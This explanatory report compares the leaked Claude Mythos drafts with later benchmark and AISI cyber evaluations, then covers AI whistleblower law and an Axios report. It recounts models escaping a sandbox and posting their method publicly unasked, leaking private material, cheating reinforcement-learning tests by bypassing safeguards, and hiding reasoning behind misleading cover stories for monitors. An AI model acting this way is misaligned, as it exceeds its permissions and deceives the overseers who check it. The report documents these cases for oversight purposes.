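The best score on GPQA Diamond is 97%, about six questions short of perfect, so the test no longer separates the strongest models well. Epoch AI also lists Gemini 3 Pro at 93% on this test, roughly two questions more than Google claimed. Leaderboards can also be out of date. A CodeSOTA list dated April 2026 still ranked Gemini 3 Pro first on GPQA Diamond with 91.9%, although Google reports 94.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

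The leading models now score almost the same on MMMU-Pro, the test on which GPT-5.1's score changed between the leak and the launch. Artificial Analysis lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 89% and Gemini 4 Argon at 88%.

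## The Claude Mythos leak compared with the official record

In March 2026 a mistake on Anthropic's website exposed draft announcements for an unreleased model, Claude Mythos. Twelve days later the company published a system card, and the UK's AI Security Institute then reported its own tests. The leaked drafts had no scores, so nobody can check them figure by figure, as they can with the Gemini 3 Pro card. But the drafts include several of Anthropic's claims about the model, and there is now enough evidence to judge most of these.

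### How the files became public

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* that Anthropic's publishing system kept everything in one central store, which people could search without logging in. Uploads were public by default, and staff had apparently forgotten to mark some documents private. Anyone who knew how to request a draft could therefore get it, even if it was not on the website.

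Many of the nearly 3,000 unpublished files seemed to be leftover images, banners and logos from old blog posts. One image had a title about an employee's parental leave. A PDF described a private retreat for the heads of large European companies at an 18th-century English manor, where guests would see unreleased Claude features.

Accounts differ slightly on who found the files. Techzine credited the security researchers Roy Paz and Alexandre Pauwels with discovering the store. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, wrote more cautiously that the two had separately located and reviewed documents and that Fortune had asked Pauwels to assess the material. The figure of nearly 3,000 comes from Pauwels. Nolan didn't report who first alerted Fortune or how long the store had been open, so other people may have copied the files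 earlier.

Fortune contacted Anthropic on Thursday 26 March, and the company closed the store to the public. Fortune published both of Nolan's articles that evening. Anthropic blamed "human error" in configuring an external tool and said that its own AI products had played no part. It also said that the files did not involve customer data, its AI systems or its security architecture.

### One model with two names

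The drafts caused some confusion because they used two names. Fortune's first report described Capybara as a new tier of models above Opus, then Anthropic's largest, and Mythos as a model that appeared to be the same thing. After alleged copies of the drafts appeared online, The Decoder reported that they were two versions of one blog post, identical except that version 1 called the model Mythos and version 2 called it Capybara.

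Whoever made the Capybara version missed the subtitle, which still announced that Anthropic had finished training Claude Mythos. Both versions also said that the name was meant to evoke "the deep connective tissue that links together knowledge and ideas", which is an odd explanation for the name Capybara. The Decoder concluded that Anthropic was choosing between two names.

Later events support this. Anthropic launched the model as Claude Mythos Preview, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company hoped to eventually offer "Mythos-class models" widely, so Mythos seems to have become the name of the tier as well. The model-comparison site LLM Stats calls Capybara an internal codename. It may also have been one, but the draft that used the name was written as a public announcement.

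### The claims and the later evidence

The table below compares four claims in the drafts with what came out later. The test scores are from the system card that Anthropic published on 7 April. The simulated attack is from the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The prices are from Anthropic's page on Project Glasswing, its programme for giving the model to organisations that defend important software. LLM Stats compared them with the price of Opus 4.6.

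| Claim in the drafts | Later evidence | Did it hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| "Dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity | 77.8% against 53.4% on SWE-bench Pro (programming); 56.8% against 40.0% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools; 83% against 67% on CyberGym (security flaws) | Yes on most tests |
| "Far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" | First model to finish a 32-step simulated network attack, in 3 of 10 attempts; an average of 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6 | Yes for exploiting flaws, unclear for finding them |
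| "Very expensive" to run and to use | $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6 | Yes for the price per token |
| A slow release that starts with defenders | Access only for selected organisations, for defensive work | Yes, and stricter than planned |

### How much better the scores were

The word "dramatically" fits some results much better than others. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six proof problems, Mythos Preview scored 97.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. On GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 science questions, they scored 94.5% and 91.3%, a gap of about six questions.

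Opus 4.6 already answered so many GPQA questions correctly that no model could have beaten it by much. When scores are this high, comparing error rates is often more informative than comparing scores. On SWE-bench Verified, for example, Mythos Preview failed 6.1% of the programming tasks, about a third of Opus 4.6's 19.2%.

Anthropic compared the scores with those of its own previous model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 95.2% on the Olympiad, so Anthropic's large improvement there mostly brought it level with a competitor. Mythos Preview led on most other tests. R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026) found a median lead of 13.1 points over the best listed competitor on the 17 tests where Mythos Preview was ahead. It also cautioned that all the figures came from Anthropic and that nobody had independently verified them.

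The card includes details that help readers judge how far to trust the scores. Two Anthropic models and one Google model graded the Olympiad proofs. Anthropic acknowledged that this could favour Mythos Preview, but it used the lowest of the three grades, and Google's model found no problems with 58 of the 60 solutions. Anthropic also left out MMMU-Pro, the test of questions with images, because it had found a large fraction of the images in its training data.

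### The lead in cyber capability

Anthropic's cybersecurity claim needed outside evidence the most, because it was the most alarming and the hardest for ordinary readers to check. The AI Security Institute's simulation, The Last Ones, represents an attack on a company's network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview made only ten attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The average number of steps it completed is better evidence of its lead, because that average also counts progress in failed attempts. The model also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

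The AI Security Institute's staff directed Mythos Preview to attack a network they had given it access to. The network had no active defenders, and the test didn't penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but it couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview also failed to finish Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial equipment. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version did better in May, completing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

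Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) is the most thorough independent review. It distinguishes finding software flaws from exploiting known ones. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released after the leak, was about three months ahead.

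The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. Among 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. However, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing, so participants may have found more flaws simply because they searched much harder. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, had already used several AI tools on it, and Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

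Epoch AI also found that some people had been arguing about different versions of Mythos Preview. An early internal version was about as good as GPT-5.5 at these tasks, while the version that partners received in April was much better. It isn't clear which version the leaked draft described, so its claim may have been less accurate when written than at launch.

Anthropic also predicted in the draft that a wave of similar models would follow, which seems to have been right. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the institute estimated in February that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded that trend. Anthropic also warned that such models would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond, but this is harder to test.

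### Cost and release

A high price per token doesn't necessarily make a task expensive. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a model can find obscure facts online, Mythos Preview got its best result with 226,000 tokens per task, while Opus 4.6 used 1.11 million. Mythos Preview's tokens cost five times as much, so a task would have cost about the same on either model if both used a similar mix of input and output.

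Prices have since fallen. Quartz (2026) gives the June launch price of the related Claude Fable 5 as $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices starting at $8 and $40 for a later Mythos model. This fits Anthropic's promise in the drafts to make the model "much more efficient before any general release", although Anthropic could have lowered prices without making its models cheaper to run.

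In the drafts, Anthropic planned to give organisations early access so they could strengthen their software, then expand access gradually. On 7 April it opened the model to 12 partners and 40 other organisations, according to LLM Stats, and said it had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available. In the system card, Anthropic attributed this decision largely to the model's cyber capabilities. The drafts suggest that the cost of running the model was another obstacle to a general release.

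The public got Fable 5 nine weeks later, with filters that pass risky requests to a weaker model. Mythos 5.2 is still limited to vetted users in cyber defence and the life sciences.

### What people learned early, and what they didn't

Because of the leak, the public knew twelve days early that the model existed, that selected customers were already testing it, that Anthropic considered it its most powerful model by far, and that the company was worried about hacking. This information had limited practical use. A security team might have decided to install updates faster, but the passages Fortune quoted didn't identify any vulnerable software. Without scores, readers also couldn't tell whether "dramatically higher" meant a gain of 3 points, as on GPQA Diamond, or 55, as on the Olympiad.

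The passages that Fortune quoted also did not describe how the model had behaved inside the company. Anthropic disclosed in the system card that it had seen a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model. In one test, the model was instructed to break out of a restricted computer and send a researcher a message. It did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites.

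In another incident, an early version of the unreleased model publicly posted internal technical material that an employee had wanted kept private. This leak had nothing to do with website settings. Anthropic admitted that it hadn't known how risky these early versions were when it first let staff use them. Anyone concerned about safety would probably have found this more important than anything in the drafts.

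### Errors in the coverage

Several outlets misreported where the claims came from. Nolan had written, in her own words, that Anthropic believed the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Euronews (2026) put almost the same words in quotation marks and attributed them to Anthropic. *Cybersecurity Stocks Fall After Anthropic AI Security Report* (2026), by the news agency dpa-AFX, referred to a "report from Anthropic", but the report was Fortune's.

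The bank Berenberg understated the news. According to ShareCompare (2026), it wrote on 27 March that it expected incremental advances and that there was no official confirmation. But Anthropic had confirmed the model the previous evening and called it a "step change".

Some coverage of the system card also contained errors. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* gives the improvement over Opus 4.6 on the Olympiad as 31 points, but the scores in the card's table differ by 55 points.

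LLM Stats reported that the model's improvement was 4.3 times the previous trend, giving only the top of Anthropic's range. Anthropic had combined many benchmarks into an index to see whether its models were improving faster than before. It found that the recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where it divided the two periods. Anthropic also warned that the estimate for Mythos Preview was very uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it well.

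### The fall in cybersecurity shares

Shares in American cybersecurity companies fell sharply on Friday 27 March, the day after Fortune's report. According to *What is Anthropic Claude Mythos?* in the Indian business newspaper Financial Express, CrowdStrike fell 5.85%, Palo Alto Networks 6.43%, Zscaler 5.89% and Tenable 9.70%. The newspaper estimated the four companies' combined loss at about $14.5 billion. CNBC's figures, as cited by the news site NCT, were similar, at roughly 6% for the three larger companies and 9% for Tenable.

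Reports differ more on exchange-traded funds, which hold shares in many companies. NCT reported that the iShares cybersecurity fund fell 4.5%, while dpa-AFX reported a fall of about 3%. Some reports may have used prices from before the market closed.

The timing is consistent with the leak causing the fall, since Fortune published its report after the market closed on Thursday. PYMNTS's *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks* says Bloomberg also attributed the fall to the report. But Barchart noted that the broader market plunged the same day because of geopolitical uncertainty, so these shares might well have fallen anyway.

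Economists often use an event study to separate such effects. They estimate how much a share usually moves when the market moves by 1%, a number called beta, and then calculate:

abnormal return = actual return − (beta × market return)

Suppose, for illustration, that the market fell 2% and CrowdStrike's beta was 1.2. The market would account for 2.4 percentage points of the stock's fall, and the remaining 3.45 might be due to the leak or to other news about the industry. Even a perfect calculation couldn't isolate the effect of the drafts, because Fortune's article also included Anthropic's confirmation.

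Investors were already nervous about Anthropic. B2B News' *Cybersecurity stocks slump on AI fears* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost nearly 10% in a day in February after Anthropic announced a tool that looks for flaws in code. CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration* describes another sell-off after the official announcement of Mythos Preview in April. Given this pattern, the leak probably contributed to the fall in March, although the pattern may also have made journalists quicker to blame Anthropic. These reports don't show how much the leak contributed.

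Investors had feared that better AI would reduce demand for security products. But by June, the announcement of Mythos had increased demand for security software, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CrowdStrike shares fall as ‘Mythos moment’ fails to cheer investors* (2026). CrowdStrike's shares still fell 7% in one day because investors had expected higher forecasts.

### Was the leak staged?

The drafts were flattering enough that some people suspected a publicity stunt. AJ Dellinger wrote in Gizmodo that the situation "plays right into the classic AI company playbook" of advertising a model by talking about its dangers. The broker XTB offered three explanations in *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026): Anthropic couldn't use its own tools effectively, the tools were weaker than it claimed, or it had leaked the material on purpose. XTB left out the most ordinary possibility, that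 an employee overlooked a setting in another company's software. We could not judge the model's quality from such a mistake.

In Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New Model Is So Scarily Powerful It Won’t Be Released*, a colleague of Dellinger's was by April "more inclined to believe the leak was real" because Anthropic had since accidentally released the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) had reported that mistake five days after the Mythos story. It is reasonable to give this some weight, since a company that makes one careless mistake is more likely to have made another.

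Anthropic did have a motive. *Anthropic data leak reveals powerful, secret Mythos AI model* (Oreskovic, 2026) mentioned that the company was considering selling shares to the public later that year, and excitement about a new model could help with that. But its motive would have been much the same in any other month. The same newsletter led with a court ruling in Anthropic's favour, so the company was already getting good publicity that day.

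The leak seems considerably more likely to have been accidental than deliberate. Anthropic's explanation is weak evidence for this, because the company would have blamed human error either way. The files are better evidence, because someone staging a leak would have had little reason to include old logos, an employee's parental leave and a private event for important customers. They would probably have noticed the wrong name in the subtitle, and they might have added some of the impressive scores. The cybersecurity professionals who analysed the files for Fortune also thought someone had forgotten to restrict access. However, a careful organiser could have hidden the drafts among genuine clutter.

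The exposure could also have been an accident that Anthropic then used to its advantage. Its spokesperson went beyond confirming that the model existed and called it "the most capable we've built to date". Companies usually praise their products when reporters ask about them, so the praise is little evidence of how the files got out.

The publishing system's records could probably settle the question. If old logos and the Mythos drafts had all been public since upload, Anthropic's account would be very hard to doubt. If someone had switched only the drafts from private to public shortly before the researchers found them, a staged leak would be much more likely. Ideally these records would come from the company that supplies the system, since Anthropic could edit its own. It would also help to know how Paz, Pauwels and Fortune each learned of the store, and whether anyone at Anthropic had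 tipped them off.

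## What employees can disclose, and what protects them

The Mythos drafts became public by mistake. An employee who leaks deliberately usually risks more, because a lab can fire or sue people who break their confidentiality agreements. Some laws limit how an employer can respond to whistleblowing, which is an insider's report of suspected wrongdoing or danger. These laws cover only certain people, subjects and recipients, and American ones seldom protect disclosures to journalists.

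In June 2024, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", objecting to broad confidentiality agreements that stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help them because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and the risks the signers feared weren't illegal yet. One signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, had put nearly $2 million of OpenAI equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, but OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

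### Who is protected in California

Suppose an engineer at a large Californian lab believes, from internal test results, that an unreleased model is dangerous. The most relevant law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which applies to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Labs seldom publish how much computation they use in training, and in January 2026 LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, could name only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to have passed the threshold. Others have very likely passed it since. The engineer can report a model before its release because the law covers risks from developing, storing and using a model as well as deploying it.

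An employee's legal protection depends heavily on her job. The strongest protection is for a "covered employee", which the California Legislature defined as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harmful theft of a model's weights and a loss of control that injures or kills someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. A member of the safety team who works on these risks clearly qualifies. An engineer who makes the model run faster probably doesn't, even if she is the first to notice the problem. LawAI thinks a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could exclude even some of the safety team, so the courts may have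 to decide.

Under the California Legislature's text, a covered employee can report a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that a catastrophic risk creates. She needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports. For a risk to count as catastrophic, the model must be able to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also do so in one of three ways:

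- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

These conditions leave out some serious dangers. LawAI points out that they exclude a cyberattack of any size if a person directs the model to carry it out, and hundreds of deaths if they happen separately. LawAI calls the 50-death threshold unprecedented, since New York's law already protects employees who report a danger to one person.

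If the engineer isn't a covered employee, she can still use section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an older law that protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the right people. SB 53 made this law more useful by creating new duties for labs. For example, a large lab must now follow its own published safety framework and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The engineer would have to allege that the lab had broken a rule, such as by skipping a safety review that its framework required, because danger alone wouldn't be enough.

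Contractors have neither protection, although LawAI notes that labs often use them for safety testing. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of contractors among the amendments to the bill. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported criticism that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. "Illusion" seems too strong, because California law now protects safety staff who report some dangers that are legal, and it didn't before.

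### Where the engineer can take her concern

**An internal report.** SB 53 requires labs with annual revenue above $500 million to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting problems. The lab must send the person who made a report monthly updates, and must share reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The engineer doesn't need to copy anything, because colleagues can open the same test results, but anonymity may not help much if only five people have seen them. LawAI also found that an employee can use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone with weak evidence could therefore use the channel correctly and still have no claim under this part of the law if the lab identified and punished her.

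A covered employee can also report to **a regulator**, either California's Attorney General or "a federal authority". The public doesn't learn the details, because these reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The Attorney General may pass them to the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets and security. Starting in January 2027, the Attorney General must also produce an annual report with anonymised information about the employees' reports. The greater difficulty is that officials may not act on a report. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

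The engineer may want to bring proof. SB 53 protects the disclosure of "information" but doesn't specify which files an employee may take. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives a person immunity from trade secret claims for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An internal evaluation could well be a trade secret. If the engineer gave it to the Attorney General to show that the lab had lied about a model, the immunity would probably apply. Immunity would be less certain if she alleged only that the model was dangerous. Telling officials which tests exist and who ran them, so that they can request the results, may be safer than copying files.

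It would make sense for the engineer to see a lawyer before contacting a regulator. A lawyer can advise her on whether she is a covered employee and what she can safely hand over, and may be able to approach officials without naming her. The trade secret immunity also covers confidential disclosures to lawyers, but only for suspected violations of law. SB 53 doesn't list private lawyers as recipients of disclosures, so talking to one mainly prepares her to report to someone else.

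Members of Congress can hold hearings and propose laws, which is useful if no law prohibits the danger. They can also publicize what they hear, so the engineer would lose some control over it. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who reports a suspected violation to a public body conducting an investigation, hearing or inquiry. A private conversation with a senator's staff is less clearly protected, because SB 53 doesn't define "a federal authority".

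**A journalist** usually learns who the source is, and the public learns what the news outlet chooses to print. A careful reporter will want documents, but handing them over increases the engineer's legal risk. Neither SB 53 nor the trade secret immunity covers a disclosure to the press, so the lab could treat it as an ordinary breach of her confidentiality agreement. A few people have done this anyway, including Christopher Wylie, who risked liability for violating his nondisclosure agreements by revealing how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested about 50 million Facebook profiles (Katyal 2019, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*). Several federal inquiries followed his disclosure.

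The engineer could also post the information publicly herself. She could explain the danger in her own words, but rivals and hackers would read the post at the same time as everyone else, and no editor would have removed dangerous details. SB 53 doesn't protect public posts either. Unless she posted anonymously, the lab would immediately know she was the source and could punish her.

### The federal bill and European law

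Congress is considering broader protection. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover former employees and contractors as well as current staff. They could report violations of federal law involving AI, and security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology. They could also report a company's failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and the bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger.

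It also lists any member or committee of Congress as a recipient, alongside regulators, law enforcement and people inside the company, but not the press. It protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so an employee who broke into a restricted system to get evidence might lose protection.

Under the bill, employees couldn't sign these rights away in a contract or be forced into arbitration before making a claim. These provisions address the complaint in the 2024 letter. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* blamed restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements for deterring whistleblowers, and announced that 22 groups had endorsed the bill.

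But the bill isn't law. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Republican who chairs that committee, introduced it on 15 May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it quickly by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

A separate House draft also includes whistleblower protections, but it would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. Depending on the final wording, that could suspend parts of SB 53 and leave employees less protected if the federal protections are weaker.

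European law is more generous to people who go public. The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 applies to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It can protect people who disclose a breach publicly if they first reported it to the authorities, who didn't take appropriate action in time. It can also protect them if they have reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that the authorities would be unlikely to deal with the breach effectively.

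The directive also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. SB 53 doesn't, which LawAI regrets because spouses in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. The directive takes effect through the national laws of EU countries, so it generally wouldn't help an engineer employed in California.

### What happens if the lab retaliates

Employers rarely admit to firing someone for raising concerns. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right.

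California has rules on proof for this kind of dispute. Under the current text on FindLaw, a legal reference site, the employee must first show that her report probably contributed to the lab's decision. The lab must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have made the same decision anyway for legitimate reasons.

A judge can also temporarily block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other employees into silence. A worker who wins can recover her legal fees. However, child safety isn't one of SB 53's catastrophic risks, so an employee who raised only that subject would probably have to show that she had reported a suspected violation of law.

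The official penalties are small. LawAI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000, or 0.002% of the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers under SB 53. A lawsuit would worry a lab more, because the employee could win damages. The federal bill would go further by giving a successful claimant her job back and double her lost pay. She would first have to complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to court if the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days.

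### Thirty earlier whistleblowers

AI whistleblowing is too recent to offer many cases, so Beri and Baker looked at other industries in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (2026). They drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers published by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that supports whistleblowers. The cases span 1978 to 2020 and 15 industries. The researchers typically spent 90 minutes to three hours on a case, using interviews and news reports to fill in 58 details, such as the person's job, motives and treatment afterwards.

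Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation. The figure is a range because 17 people definitely suffered it and the researchers couldn't tell in three other cases. Harassment and unjust dismissal were the most common forms, and four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged the careers of around half the sample but helped at least 17%.

At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, and at least a third also had a grudge. Neither motive shows whether a person's information is correct.

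Financial motives played a part in 27% of the cases, even though only four people had used a process that could have rewarded them. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any resulting fine, modeled on the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays 10% to 30% of the penalties that follow from a tip.

A similar scheme would be a weak incentive under SB 53, which caps fines at $1 million per violation. Even at the maximum fine, a whistleblower would receive $100,000 to $300,000 for one violation, far less than the nearly $2 million that Kokotajlo put at risk. Beri and Baker conclude more generally that fines must outweigh what a company gains from breaking the law, and that AI whistleblowers may need a bigger share than the SEC pays. SB 53 offers no reward, and Legal 500 notes that the federal bill doesn't either.

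Only four of the 30 people sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but two later lost it, including Chelsea Manning, who leaked to WikiLeaks. These figures may understate how often whistleblowers want anonymity, because those who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous and appear on a public list. Beri and Baker recognise this problem and recommend that an AI whistleblower office accept anonymous tips, either online or through a lawyer.

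The researchers also found that people tended to turn to outsiders over time. Half made their first report internally, but at least 83% made their last one to someone outside their organisation. At least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. This suggests that a lab may prevent more leaks with a reporting channel that visibly gets problems fixed than with another warning about confidentiality.

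The study can't show how often whistleblowing works, because it includes only people who succeeded in drawing attention to a problem. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing and 50 succeed. Researchers who draw 30 cases from those 50 will find 30 successes. They would also find 30 if 950 had succeeded, so they can't use the sample to tell a 5% success rate from a 95% one.

Retaliation rates have a similar problem, and they could be too high or too low. Dramatic mistreatment makes a case more famous, but an employer that silences someone early may keep the case off the lists. Even in a representative sample of 30, chance could move the rate by about 18 percentage points either way.

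The SEC's figures, unlike the famous cases, include the many tips that come to nothing. The agency received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year and paid awards to 47 people, according to Beri and Baker, or roughly one award for every 530 tips. The true success rate is uncertain, because an award can come years after a tip and some useful tips don't qualify for one. Still, an engineer who expects a typical report to end like the famous cases will probably be disappointed.

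### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026, more than two dozen people used the press to warn about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. Their most serious claim was that some models had become difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Mills reports two explanations. The first concerns reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests. More capable models get better at cheating, sometimes by bypassing safeguards, when that raises their score.

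The second concerns the written reasoning that researchers have used to monitor models. According to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people checking it. Some of the sources thought researchers could solve the problem, but others weren't convinced. The headline, which called the models "too powerful to ever release", was therefore stronger than the article.

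OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow down releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow time for more security. In the replies Mills quoted, neither spokesperson disputed that the models were hard to control, but spokespeople often avoid arguing about details, so this doesn't confirm the claim. Anthropic's reply does support the narrower claim that safety and security work was already slowing development. IBTimes UK noted that the article contained no answer from executives to the allegation that they would put profit ahead of safety.

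Democrats in Congress reacted quickly. Representative Greg Casar of Texas wanted the public to "hear directly from these employees" and called on Democrats to prioritise oversight of AI labs. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the following year to act. Schatz already sponsored the federal whistleblower bill, which would protect employees who took such warnings to Congress.

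Readers can't check much of what the sources said. Mills didn't identify the models or tests, or give the number of failures. The sources included people outside the two companies, and the article doesn't make clear how many had seen the tests themselves. If many of them heard about the same experiments from the same colleagues, the number of sources adds little to the evidence.

Other facts make the general claim more believable. OpenAI had acknowledged that two of its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, as IBTimes UK pointed out, and Anthropic had described incidents of its own in the Mythos Preview system card. But nearly all of Anthropic's incidents involved earlier versions of the model, and a warning about an early version may be true but already out of date.

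Mills's article also doesn't show whether either lab broke a rule, although an official with access to the records could determine this. Under SB 53, a model's attempt to deceive its developer isn't a critical safety incident if it happens in a test designed to provoke deception. The labs may have had nothing to report to the state if their models hid their reasoning only in such tests, but if a model did so during ordinary work and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, its developer should have reported it.

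Kokotajlo's dispute with OpenAI was much easier to assess than the Axios sources' claims, because he gave his name and objected to a specific agreement that reporters could ask to see. OpenAI could also fix the problem by changing its terms. The Axios sources described a research problem that may have no quick solution, so press attention could at most change how much time and money the labs spent on it, or whether Congress acted.

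### The case for and against going to the press

The main argument for going to the press is that official routes can fail even when everyone follows the rules. The Attorney General may receive a convincing report of a danger but have no clear power to intervene, and the public may never learn of the report. If the dangerous conduct is legal, only a new law or a change of mind at the lab will end it, and public pressure can help with both. Bommasani and colleagues recommended whistleblower protections partly because such protections can provide more transparency than developers' own disclosures do.

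The most common objection to leaks is that insiders offer only part of the evidence. An engineer may see a model fail a test in March and leave before another team fixes the problem in April. A defender of leaks could reply that labs also choose which facts to publish, and that they are free to release the rest of the evidence. This reply is only partly convincing, because a lab may need weeks to check its records and may be unable to publish some results safely. Meanwhile, many readers will remember only the first story. An insider can reduce the problem by giving dates and model versions and saying what she doesn't know.

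Disclosures can also help attackers get past a lab's safeguards. This is a strong argument against posting raw documents online, but a much weaker one against the Axios report, which described the problems in general terms that would be of little use to a hacker. The details that would make a claim easy to verify are often the ones that are dangerous to publish. A regulator can examine those details in private, so employees have good reason to go to one first if it has the power to act.

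Finally, leaks can damage trust inside a lab. Researchers who expect to see their messages in a newspaper may stop writing down their doubts, and managers may show worrying test results to fewer people. Some of the employees best placed to notice a danger would then never hear about it. Beri and Baker found that half of their whistleblowers began with an internal report, which suggests that trust has often broken down before anyone calls a journalist. A leak can still do harm, since colleagues who had nothing to do with it may also lose access to information.

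It seems reasonable for an employee to try internal and official channels first, and to go to the press if these fail or nobody there has the power to act. An imminent danger could justify going public sooner. The EU's whistleblower directive roughly follows this approach. Under California's SB 53, an employee who followed the same steps could still lose protection by going to the press.

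## How labs prevent leaks and respond to them

The leaks of Claude Mythos, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 all began with ordinary mistakes: a file on the wrong setting, a document posted too soon and a model's name in public code. Labs can prevent most such mistakes with little effort. Deliberate leaks are harder to stop. Labs usually try to do so by letting fewer people see the material, but that also leaves fewer people to notice anything wrong in it.

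### Guarding against mistakes

The Mythos drafts got out because Anthropic's publishing system made uploads public by default. If staff forgot to change the setting for, say, 1% of 3,000 private files, 30 would be open to anyone, and probably nobody at the company would notice. If uploads were private by default, the same forgetfulness would leave some finished pages missing from the website, which would do less harm and soon draw a complaint. A lab can also run a program that tries to open every unpublished file from outside the company, without logging in, and raises an alarm if it succeeds.

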